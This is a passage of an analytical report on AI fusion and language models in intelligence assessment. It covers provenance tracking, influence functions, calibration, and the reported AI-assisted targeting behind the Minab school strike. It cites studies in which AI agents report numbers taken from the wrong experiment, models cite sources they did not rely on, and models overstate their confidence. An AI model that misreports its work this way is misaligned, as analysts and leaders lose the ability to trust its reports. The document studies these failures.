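Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction may backfire, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they didn't test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts. An agency's choice of model and settings could therefore determine how many qualifiers reach a reader, and both the leader and the analyst may be unaware of those choices.

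The study also compared the models' summaries with those that medical experts had already written of the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the experts' summaries. This is a high standard for the models, because the experts were writing for other experts and had little reason to exaggerate. The people who drafted the 2002 white paper on Iraq had a public case to support and might have done no better than the models.

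These results may not carry over to intelligence work. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test whether models drop source descriptors, confidence levels or dissents, and a change from "did" to "does" can be harmless. Their results were stable when they repeated some of the tests, but the last tests were in March 2025, and the models are several generations old by late 2026. Newer models may do better, but the study gives no reason to assume so, because ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 both did worse than older models from the same companies. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training for helpfulness may have led newer models to favour confident, widely applicable answers over careful ones.

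### Fused targets in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American planners used fused output to choose targets. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) quotes Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who calls Maven "essentially an overlay" that fuses sensor data, satellite imagery and intelligence on enemy troops.

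As planners prepared for the Iran war, Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to anonymous sources who spoke to the Washington Post and are cited in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Anews adds that American forces had also used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but does not explain what the model contributed.

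One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that UN experts concluded the building was the intended point of impact. The site was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to the UN experts cited in The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the school had operated there since 2016, had murals and a playground, and was separated from the compound by a wall.

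The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites people familiar with the Pentagon's investigation, who said that an American analyst noticed the change and entered a remark about it in a digital tool in 2019. But the tool wasn't linked to the military's official database for developing targets. Officials reviewed the building several more times over the following years, and nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry.

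Maven's role in the strike is disputed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some military staff expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. It has since developed features for re-examining the intelligence behind a target.

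The case is some evidence that people may trust a fusion system to have checked records that it has only combined. The staff had to assess more than 1,000 possible targets within days, which left them little time to check the original records. The case is only weak evidence that machine learning loses track of sources, because the remark was missing from the targeting database long before the war.

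The reviews also show how circular reporting can survive human oversight. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the proposed target, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in its military label stayed high throughout. A commander could easily take several approvals as several pieces of evidence, but if the reviewers all relied on the same database entry, their agreement added very little. American doctrine includes an optional check, target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and disagreements about what a site is. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it remains unclear whether anyone ordered this check before the Iran strikes.

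These accounts concern planners and commanders. They do not show what President Trump or his senior officials saw before he ordered the attack, whether anyone told them which targets Maven had proposed, or whether machine fusion shaped the assessments of Iran that they read. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. He may be right about their strategy, but his remark does not show what intelligence they had or whether they questioned it.

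The Pentagon's investigators submitted their report in April, according to the Los Angeles Times. Members of Congress demanded its release in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In September the Pentagon told reporters that it was still investigating and had nothing to announce.

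## Can provenance be recorded through a fused product?

Engineers can record exactly which reports go into a fusion model and what people later do with its output, but they can only test or estimate how much each report influenced that output. The more of the combining an agency leaves to a trained model, therefore, the less of the provenance it can recover.

### A graph for one alert

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a method called PROV for recording provenance in any field, from genomics to journalism. According to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing data, W3C set up a working group in 2011 and published twelve PROV documents in April 2013.

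W3C's *PROV-DM* defines a data model with three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as a report, a photograph or a sentence. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities, such as translating a report. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that is responsible for an entity or an activity.

Suppose a fusion system issues an alert that Country A's garrison three is preparing to move its launchers. A reader tracing the alert backwards first reaches the fusion run that generated it at ten past six on Wednesday morning. That run used three entities: a count of the garrison's radio messages, the label "fuel trucks", and a database row based on the supply officer's report that trucks had left his depot. Image-recognition software produced the label from Tuesday's satellite photograph. The row came from a translation of the case officer's original report. Each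 activity also links to an agent, such as the translator or the engineer who set the system's alert threshold.

An analyst who doubts the claim about the trucks can follow two links to the photograph. If someone finds that the photograph is a year old, the same links lead forward to the alert and to any paragraph an analyst based on that alert. The analyst can also go from the database row back to the original report, which may mention the officer's hopes for resettlement.

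PROV also has bundles, which are sets of provenance statements with a provenance of their own, so a later reader can find out who compiled the record and when. That information would have helped readers of the NSA's selective chronology of the Gulf of Tonkin incident.

A graph contains only the links that people or software create. Even a perfect record of everything in the American targeting database would not have included the analyst's remark about the school at Minab.

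### Tags on American intelligence

American agencies already attach machine-readable tags to much of their intelligence. ODNI's *IC Technical Specifications* lists more than fifty formats, including ones for classification markings and country names. None has "provenance" or "lineage" in its title, but several can carry parts of a provenance record.

The most relevant format is ODNI's *Source Citations*, which covers the numbered endnotes in finished assessments. ODNI says it is meant to make it easier to trace collected information to analysts' judgements, and to let collectors see how often analysts use their material, so that managers can decide what to collect. ODNI's *XML Data Encoding Specification for Trusted Data Format* sets out a separate format that binds tags to the data they describe, so that a file and its markings stay together.

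These tags have a practical use when a source turns out to be false. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) requires each agency to be able to quickly find any of its own products that repeat or rest on a report since withdrawn. The agency must then promptly notify everyone who received those products. Each notice must explain why the agency is withdrawing the report and name a contact for more information. Agencies must also use a few standard terms in the title, such as "substantive recall", instead of older ones such as "burn notice" and "fabrication notice".

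If officials had followed a rule like this, it would have dealt with two of the failures over Iraq. The Defense Intelligence Agency failed to withdraw the fabricator's report, and SIS did not send the withdrawal notice to Blair's office.

However, endnotes identify only the source the analyst cites. If that source is a fusion system's alert, the endnote can identify the alert correctly and still give the reader no way to trace it back to the supply officer. Agencies would need to link the citation to a graph like the one above, and the published list of formats does not show whether any has done so.

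### Which sources could the judgement lose?

The graph for the garrison alert shows that the fusion run used three inputs, but its basic links don't show whether the alert needed all of them. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives an exact way to record this for databases.

Call the radio count *a*, the satellite photograph *b* and the supply officer's report *c*. Suppose the system follows a rule: raise an alert if radio traffic has doubled and fuel trucks are on the move. Either the photograph or the officer can establish the second condition. The system can therefore reach the alert from *a* and *b*, or from *a* and *c*. In the method of Green and colleagues, multiplication joins sources that a result needs together, and addition joins alternative routes to the result. The provenance of the alert is:

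ab + ac

If the photograph proves to be a year old, an analyst sets *b* to zero, which leaves *ac*, so the alert stands. If the radio count was a fault in the receiver, *a* is zero and the alert has no remaining support. A plain list of sources would be "a, b, c" for this alert, for one with the provenance *abc*, which fails if any one source fails, and for one with the provenance *a + b + c*, which survives the loss of any two.

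Green and colleagues give an example of two database results that both depend on the records *r* and *s*. The provenance of the first is 2r² + rs, and the provenance of the second is 2s² + rs. If *r* is unreliable, the first result is no longer supported but the second still is, and a list of the records behind each result would not show this difference.

The exponents help catch circular reporting. A term such as *r*² means that one route to the result used the same record twice. Three independent officers would appear as *abc*, while one officer counted three times would appear as *a*³. This works only if the system links all three reports to him. If two agencies have given him different codenames, he will appear as two letters.

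Suppose two agencies cite each other, and each accepts a claim if its own source reports it or if the other agency has accepted it. The number of routes to the claim is then infinite, because each agency can always cite the other once more. Green and colleagues handle such cases with infinite sums. If the analyst only wants to know whether the claim stands, the sum reduces to the condition that at least one of the two original sources must be sound.

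Analysts can also use the expression to calculate probabilities, but they need to avoid double-counting. Suppose the radio count has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the other two sources each have a 50 per cent chance, and their errors are unrelated. Substituting these probabilities into *ab + ac* gives 0.4 + 0.4, or 80 per cent, which is too high because it double-counts the cases in which all three sources are right. The correct figure is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 60 per cent.

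The 2007 method covers rules that select and combine records, but not rules that depend on a record's absence. This is a serious gap for intelligence, where absence can be the best evidence available, as it was during the false alarm of November 1979.

### Why the method fails inside a trained model

A database rule either uses a record or doesn't, but a neural network mixes its inputs so thoroughly that an accurate expression for its output would include nearly every input in nearly every term. If engineers remove a photograph and the score drops from 0.87 to 0.81, they can't say whether the judgement still holds until someone chooses a threshold, and another office might choose a different one.

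It isn't clear what removing an input means. A database can simply lack a record, but a network that takes a radio count as input must have some number in that place. A zero would mean that the garrison had gone silent, which might be a sign of an attack. If the engineers put in the average count instead, they may get a different score and reach a different view of how much the radio traffic mattered.

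A PROV graph can still include the fusion run as a single activity, along with its inputs, model version and settings. Engineers who have all of these can rerun the model without the photograph, even years later. But the link from the photograph to the alert shows only that the photograph was an input, and the network might have ignored it.

### Which training data shaped the output?

An error can also enter a model in training, long before the crisis. Suppose engineers trained the fusion model on records of past deployments, and one record described a yearly exercise as a real move. The score of 0.87 may then be too high even if all of today's reports are accurate.

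The influence of a training example is the difference between a model's output and the output it would have given if trained without that example. The direct way to measure it is to retrain the model without the example and compare the outputs. If a model has 100,000 training examples and takes an hour to train, checking every example would take one computer more than eleven years. The measurements would also be noisy, because two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different models.

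Influence functions are a statistical shortcut that Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For a model trained on *n* examples, they estimate the effect of removing example *z* as:

change in output ≈ (1/n) × g · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Here g(z) is how the model's error on example *z* changes with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and g is how the output changes with them. H describes how steeply the average error over all the examples rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If it rises steeply, removing one example will not move the weights far.

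The simplest possible model predicts the average of its training numbers. If ten numbers average 5 and one of them is 14, removing the 14 lowers the average to 4, a true change of −1. The formula estimates this change as (5 − 14)/10, or −0.9, without retraining the model.

The method is much harder to apply to large networks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), used further approximations to apply it to language models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that the influence on an output was usually spread over many training passages, so an analyst who asked for "the source" of a sentence would often get a long list of small contributions.

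Ilyas and Engstrom, in *MAGIC* (2025), report that for large models the estimates of existing methods often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. Their own method comes close to the best possible accuracy, but it works back through the entire training run for each output it explains. An agency might do this for an inquiry but is unlikely to do so for every alert.

Searching for matching text takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (2025), by Liu, Blanton and colleagues, describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a language model's answer and its training data within seconds. The tool needs access to the training data, and a match doesn't prove that the passage influenced the answer.

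All this makes recalls difficult. If an agency withdraws a report that it used to train a model, it can estimate which outputs the report affected, but it can't be certain. Retraining without the report is the safest remedy for future outputs, but it doesn't correct the assessments that leaders have already read.

### Supporting citations and citations the model used

Language models can write their own citations, but they may not have relied on the sources they cite. Researchers call a citation faithful if the model did rely on it. Suppose a retrieval system tells a minister's adviser that Country A will probably move its missiles, and cites Tuesday's satellite images. The images show fuel trucks, so they support the claim. But the model may have based the claim on the supply officer's report, or on something it learned in training about Country A's behaviour in spring, and then cited the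 images because they fitted.

The difference matters to a leader who wants to test the judgement, because the adviser could spend an hour confirming that the images are recent and clear and still learn nothing about the hearsay that produced the answer.

Support is easier to measure, because a person can compare the claim with its source. Wu, Wu and colleagues measured it for answers to medical questions in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025). Depending on the model, 50 to 90 per cent of answers lacked full support from the sources they cited. Even with GPT-4o and web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements had no support. Those models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may well cite better.

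A citation is faithful if the model used the cited document to produce its answer. To test this, researchers have to change the documents and see how the model responds. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2025), found that up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful. That is the highest figure from their experiment, not a typical rate for today's systems, but it shows that a model can often cite a document that fits its answer without having used it.

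An agency could try a simple version of this test by deleting the cited passage and asking again. If the answer changes, the passage probably mattered, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret. With a provenance of *ab + ac*, deleting *b* leaves the answer unchanged because *c* can replace it, even if the system had used *b*.

Asking the model which source it used is no more reliable. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2023 studies which found that a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

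### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a similar problem in research papers written by AI agents, which are language models that can run code and carry out long tasks. Nine agents had each tried fifteen open scientific problems for a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, producing 135 papers and the complete files behind them. Only 21 papers passed the benchmark's integrity checks, and commentators tended to conclude that the agents had invented their results.

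The researchers chose 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and tried to trace each one to the agents' files. They set aside 45 that were not results. Of the remaining 211, 158 were traceable and 53 had no proper support. Only six of those 53 were missing from the files, while the other 47 were in the files but belonged to something else. After the researchers adjusted for how they had drawn the sample, these misattributed numbers made up 81 per cent of the unsupported ones.

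In one paper, an agent gave 1.57 as a measure of extra computing work, but the only matching number in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. In another, the agent credited its new method with a score that came from the older method the new one was meant to beat. NSA analysts made this kind of mistake in August 1964, when they attached a real North Vietnamese message to the wrong day.

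Checking that a number exists somewhere in the files is therefore almost useless. That test accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker, which compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around the matching number in the files. It then repeats the search with slightly different numbers and certifies the original only if it fits better than all of them. They also gave the evidence to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to judge. The results below are for 129 numbers, 94 of them traceable, that they had not used to tune any of the methods.

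| Method | Numbers accepted | Wrongly accepted | Traceable numbers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 33 | 0 |
| Language model | 102 | 11 | 3 |
| Strict checker | 57 | 6 | 43 |
| Checker and language model agree | 52 | 1 | 43 |

An agency could use the two methods together and send an analyst anything on which their results differ. It should not treat a failed check as proof of an error. In the two samples, 57 and 72 per cent of the numbers that the checker did not certify were traceable. At those rates, an adviser who removed every unverified claim from a warning would remove more traceable claims than untraceable ones.

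The checker certified 76 per cent of the numbers from one of OpenAI's agents and 63 per cent from the other, but only 8 to 17 per cent for the remaining seven agents. The researchers suggest that agents insert numbers directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them, which would prevent most of these errors. Makers of intelligence software could do the same with dates, places and counts.

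The study covers one benchmark, and two members of the research team labelled the numbers. Intelligence reports are mostly prose, with fewer exact numbers to match, so both the error rate and the checker's success could be quite different. The same type of error is likely to occur in a fusion system, because it also handles thousands of similar items that are easy to confuse.

### Keeping and using the record

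The checker could not process all 135 papers. Sixteen had more than ten gigabytes of files, which was too much for the researchers' computer, and another fifteen exceeded the time limit. Sensor datasets are far larger. A single drone camera that sends five megabits a second produces about 54 gigabytes a day, so an agency with a hundred such drones would need over 160 terabytes to store a month of video. The graph takes little space, but its links stop working if the agency deletes the video.

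Agencies can save space by keeping the original inputs and the exact version of the model, and recalculating the steps in between when someone asks. They still have to decide how long to keep the inputs and the model. For sources that change or disappear, such as a chat transcript, ODNI requires agencies to keep a record for at least one year. If the product has a stated time horizon, as an Estimate does, the agency must keep the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. Hanyok, the NSA's historian, was working 37 years after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, much longer than these rules require agencies to keep source records.

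The record is also secret, and may need tighter access restrictions than the assessment it explains. A foreign spy who read *ab + ac* would learn that the Americans had three sources and that losing *a* would blind them, even without knowing what the letters stood for. ODNI has analysts remove sourcing from anything they publish. In less secret copies, analysts can keep one kind of document identifier, which is unclassified, even if they cut the rest. A reader without access to the report can then give that identifier to someone who has access and ask what it refers to.

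Allied intelligence often arrives as a conclusion with little information about how it was reached. ODNI allows coalition forces to use its Trusted Data Format but does not require them to. An American endnote must name the country whose service supplied the report, which may be all that the Americans know. In the graph, such a report is an entity with nothing before it. Suppose a judgement has the provenance *a + d*, where *d* is the ally's report. If *a* is lost, *d* still seems to support the judgement. But if the ally got its story from the officer behind *a*, then *d* is really *a*, and the judgement has only one source. Only the ally can reveal this, and it may have promised the officer not to. Until the ally reveals it, the cautious methods for combining estimates of unknown origin are the best protection.

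Finally, a complete record may be too long to read in a crisis. ODNI tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources, and a graph for a month of sensor data could have millions of links. A leader needs the few links whose loss would change the judgement. If rules combined the sources, software can identify these links from the provenance expression and state them in a sentence: "This warning fails without the radio count, but would survive the loss of either the photograph or the supply officer's report."

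Engineers have to find a trained model's critical sources by running it again with some of them removed. Three sources can be removed in only seven combinations, but twenty can be removed in more than a million. Engineers could remove each of the twenty alone and then in pairs with 210 runs, which a fast model might finish before the briefing. They would miss cases where three or more sources could substitute for one another. Even so, the briefer could tell the president which single report the warning depended on most, and an officer could start checking that report immediately.

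## Is a model's confidence score the same as analytic confidence?

A fusion system's warning usually comes with a confidence score, such as 0.87 for the launchers at garrison three. At best, the score shows how often the model has been right about similar inputs, and even that depends on how engineers tested the model. The score is not a likelihood or a measure of analytic confidence.

### Where the number comes from

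An image classifier calculates a raw score for each label it knows. Suppose it examines an object under a camouflage net and produces 4 for "launcher", 1 for "fuel truck" and 0 for "crane". Raw scores have no natural scale, so the software usually converts them with a formula called softmax:

score for a label = e^(its raw score) / sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula gives 0.94 for "launcher" and 0.06 for the other two labels together. Because the formula divides by the total, the scores always add up to one, even if the object is an inflatable decoy and none of the labels fits.

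Engineers can also change the score without new evidence, and they have a good reason to. If they halve the raw scores before applying the formula, "launcher" drops from 0.94 to 0.74 but is still the top label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that large classifiers were often overconfident, and that dividing the raw scores by one well-chosen number corrected much of the error. Engineers choose that number by comparing scores with the right answers on images they kept out of training. Without such a comparison, nobody knows whether labels scored 0.94 are right 94 times in a hundred or 70.

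### Checking scores against answers

A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the detections it scores at 0.9 are launchers. Engineers measure this by grouping detections by score and comparing the average score in each group with the share that were correct. The figures below are invented.

| Score band | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
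|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each band. Here it is 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.05. This average understates the gap in the top band, whose detections are the most likely to reach a leader. The scores in that band imply 25 mistakes in 500 detections, but the model made 60.

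A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If one image in a hundred contains a launcher, a program that gives every image a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find a launcher. Calibration averaged over all detections can also hide errors in particular terrain. If a model scores every detection at 0.88, and half its detections are in desert, where it is right 98 per cent of the time, and half in forest, where it is right 78 per cent of the time, its overall calibration error is zero. A leader asking about a forest garrison needs the 78 per cent figure.

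Calibration also gets out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models degraded in 91 per cent of cases, as the data they were used on drifted from their training data. They also describe a feedback loop in which a biased model influences what people collect next, the new data share its bias, and the model then gives its predictions higher confidence scores. If a detector helps to decide where satellites are pointed, rising scores may therefore be a sign of this bias.

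### Right 95 per cent of the time, or 15

Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of the images that contain launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that don't. Engineers test it on a set in which half the images contain launchers, because a more realistic set would contain too few launchers to learn much from. The agency then uses it on satellite images of which only 1 per cent contain launchers.

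| | Test images | Field images |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Containing launchers | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct detections | 4,500 | 90 |
| False detections | 250 | 495 |
| Share of detections that are right | 95% | 15% |
| Share of all images sorted correctly | 92.5% | 95% |

The detector works as well in the field as in the test, but so many more field images have no launchers that its false detections far outnumber the correct ones.

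The overall accuracy in the bottom row is the more misleading figure. It rises in the field because nearly all the images there are empty and the detector correctly ignores most of them. A program that never reported a launcher would score even higher, at 99 per cent. A salesman could truthfully call the detector 95 per cent accurate even though about six in seven of its detections are false.

The number could reach a leader like this. An engineer writes in the test report that 95 per cent of detections were right. The software's designers print "95% confidence" next to each detection on the analyst's screen. The analyst writes that imagery shows launchers outside garrison three, "with 95% confidence". The briefer tells the president that analysts are almost certain. On the American scale, "almost certain" starts at 95 per cent, and 15 per cent counts as "very unlikely". Nobody lied or miscalculated,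 but the designers applied a figure that was true of the test images to images of another kind, and everyone after them accepted it.

Analysts can correct the figure if they know how common launchers are in the images. The detector flags 90 per cent of images with launchers and 5 per cent of those without, so a detection multiplies the odds of a launcher by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, or a probability of 15 per cent. If launchers usually appear in three in ten images of the road outside garrison three, the same detection there gives 89 per cent. A second detection an hour later would raise the original 15 per cent to 77, but only if the detector's errors on the two images were independent. If it mistakes a crane for a launcher at noon, it will probably do so again at one o'clock, so a person or a different sensor should check the spot.

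The correction is much harder in a crisis. If Country A has begun to disperse its missiles, far more launchers are on its roads than last month, and last month's rate is useless. But the president is still trying to find out whether the dispersal has begun. Analysts have to make the starting estimate from other evidence, and they should tell the president what it was.

### What analysts mean by confidence

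Even the corrected figure is only the probability that an object is a launcher. It doesn't indicate why the launcher is there, and a crew might have driven it out for repairs. In an assessment, likelihood applies to the claim the leader has to act on, such as a move out of the garrisons within ten days.

Analytic confidence, which analysts should also explain under ODNI's *ICD 203*, is vaguer than it looks. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) break it into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the judgement would change in response to new information.

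By reliability they mean how far a judgement rests on evidence about the particular case rather than on what the analyst assumed beforehand. For example, a doctor might tell a patient she is very unlikely to have a certain disease only because the disease is rare. Another doctor might give her the same probability after a long series of tests, and that judgement would be more reliable because it rests on evidence about her. The program that never reports a launcher is much like the doctor who runs no tests.

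The range of reasonable opinion is the spread of estimates that analysts think someone could defend. Two teams might both put the chance of a missile move at 60 per cent, but one might accept anything from 55 to 65 and the other anything from 20 to 90. Responsiveness is how far further work might shift the estimate. A leader has a reason to wait if tomorrow's satellite pass could move it to 10 per cent or to 95, but not if nothing new will arrive before the deadline. A score of 0.6 is compatible with all these situations. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that treating statistical output as an objective measure of such ambiguity is usually a mistake, because most statistical models depend on debatable assumptions. The detector's most doubtful assumption was that conditions in the field would resemble those in the test.

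PHIA bases Britain's Analytical Confidence Ratings on three categories, and a model's score covers little of what they assess. Under "information base", an analyst would ask whether anything besides one detector and one photograph supports the judgement. Under "analytical rigour", the analyst would ask whether anyone had tested other explanations, such as decoys or the yearly exercise. "Complexity and volatility" covers how fast the situation is changing, and missile crews can change it overnight. The detector's test results belong mostly under "information base", so an analyst could accept a well-calibrated score of 0.95 and still give the judgement a low confidence rating.

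A low confidence rating can affect a leader's decision. Friedman and Zeckhauser retell an example from the memoirs of Michael Hayden, who as director of the CIA briefed President Bush in 2007 on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden thought it obvious that the site was part of a weapons programme. But his analysts had found no plant for reprocessing the fuel and no work on a weapon, so he told Bush, "I can only give this to you with low confidence." Bush answered that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, which was hard to justify with low confidence, and that the United States would not strike.

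This is one man's recollection, and after Iraq Bush had other reasons to be careful. But it is unusually direct evidence that a leader held back because of a confidence level, although Israel bombed the building that September anyway. Hayden also gave the reasons for the confidence level. An image model could have correctly scored the building at 0.99 for "reactor", and Bush would have learned nothing from that score about the missing parts of the programme.

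### Decades of unclear labels

American intelligence analysts took the idea of "confidence" from statistics, where it describes the margin of error around a number. The earliest example in a National Intelligence University history, which ODNI released in 2024, is from 1953, when officials working on an estimate of the Soviet bloc suggested giving each production figure its own degree of confidence. Four years later Brigadier General Washington Platt argued that analysts should work out the reliability of each fact, the precision of each quantity and the probability of each conclusion, and make all this clear to the reader. The idea didn't take hold, and Sherman Kent, the CIA's best-known writer on analysis, left confidence out of his 1964 essay on words such as "probable".

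In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried a scheme close to Platt's, using percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but then dropped it. In 1984, after a contentious estimate on Soviet chemical weapons, a committee drew up a "Confidence Level Table", but it matched phrases to ranges of probability and so described likelihood rather than confidence. By the 2002 estimate on Iraq, analysts were labelling their confidence high, moderate or low without explaining the labels.

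The first version of ICD 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their level of confidence and give the basis for it, but did not define confidence. Most agencies settled on the same three labels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave source quality the most weight, and some also counted assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Senior readers complained, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director at ODNI, ordered separate statements of likelihood and confidence in the President's Daily Brief. The 2015 directive extended the rule. Agencies were still rewriting their guidance in late 2018, and most products seemed to default to "moderate", so leaders could learn very little from the label.

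Experts disagree about which combinations of likelihood and confidence make sense. The National Intelligence University's history calls it nonsensical to judge, in an invented example, that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but to hold that judgement with low confidence. Yet Hayden gave Bush much the same pairing on al-Kibar, and Bush apparently understood it. The pairing makes sense if confidence describes the evidence, since someone can be nearly certain for general reasons and still admit that the evidence is thin, but not if it describes how sure the analyst feels. American guidance has never quite made clear which meaning is intended.

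A NATO research group called SAS-114, made up of scientists from several allied countries, studied how intelligence services describe uncertainty. Its final report, published in 2020, found that national standards attach different ranges to the same words, and that the rules on analytic confidence list factors to consider without explaining how to combine them into one level. Two careful analysts could therefore apply the same rules to the same evidence and choose different labels. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) notes that official vocabularies vary greatly and that few have been tested empirically. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) found that analysts use a wide variety of phrases, leave out some of the official ones, and may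 use others in ways the standards don't intend.

Human estimates of likelihood have a better record than human confidence labels. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts with what later happened. The forecasts were well calibrated, and the errors came mainly from too much caution. A label such as "moderate confidence" can't be tested in the same way, because it doesn't imply that the analyst will be right any particular share of the time. An agency could at least count how often later evidence forced analysts to revise judgements at each confidence level. High-confidence judgements ought to need revision less often.

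Engineers can check a detector's scores against thousands of known answers, which nobody can do with an analyst's label. But an analyst can explain why the label is "low", as Hayden did, and the detector can't explain its scores.

### Language models and the word "likely"

Engineers can get a confidence figure from a language model in at least three ways. They can read the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. They can ask the model for a percentage, which it generates in the same way as any other text. Or they can ask the same question twenty times and count how often the answers agree. The three figures may differ widely, so a label such as "model confidence: 90%" is incomplete unless the reader knows which method produced it.

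Models' stated confidence percentages were a poor guide to their accuracy in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Phan, Gatti and colleagues asked several models very hard academic questions and requested a confidence figure with each answer. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 each got fewer than one in ten right, and their calibration errors were all above 70 per cent. The researchers had screened out questions that leading models could already answer, so the results exaggerate how overconfident the models would be on ordinary questions, though intelligence questions are seldom ordinary.

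*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on tasks that included identifying sketches. Gemini predicted it would identify about ten of twenty sketches. It averaged fewer than one, yet afterwards it estimated that it had got about fourteen right. People were overconfident too, but they adjusted their estimates better after doing the task. An official who asks a chatbot "are you sure?" may therefore get a more confident answer for no good reason.

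Training explains part of this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, argues that most tests give no marks for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. On one test of factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly but only 26 per cent wrongly, because it declined to answer about half the questions. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although most agencies would surely prefer GPT-5-thinking-mini. The paper proposes deducting marks for errors. If a right answer earns one mark and a wrong one loses nine, guessing improves a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 90 per cent.

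All these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may state their confidence more accurately, but how often they are right will still depend on base rates. Suppose a model checks the claims in a draft assessment against the files, and accepts 95 per cent of the claims that have support and 30 per cent of those that don't. If three-quarters of the claims have support, about 90 per cent of the claims it accepts will be supported, but if only one in ten has support, that share falls to about a quarter.

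Models can also misread words of probability. *An evaluation of estimative uncertainty in large language models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people's readings of some of these words but not others. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ten models what probability a speaker had in mind when calling something "likely" or "doubtful". Seven gave roughly human answers. But the models' answers also depended on whether the statement was true, which should not have affected their reading of what the speaker meant. A system summarising a dissent might therefore misjudge how doubtful the dissenters were because its training data favoured the majority view. It might also treat an American "unlikely" and a British one as equivalent, although the two cover different ranges.

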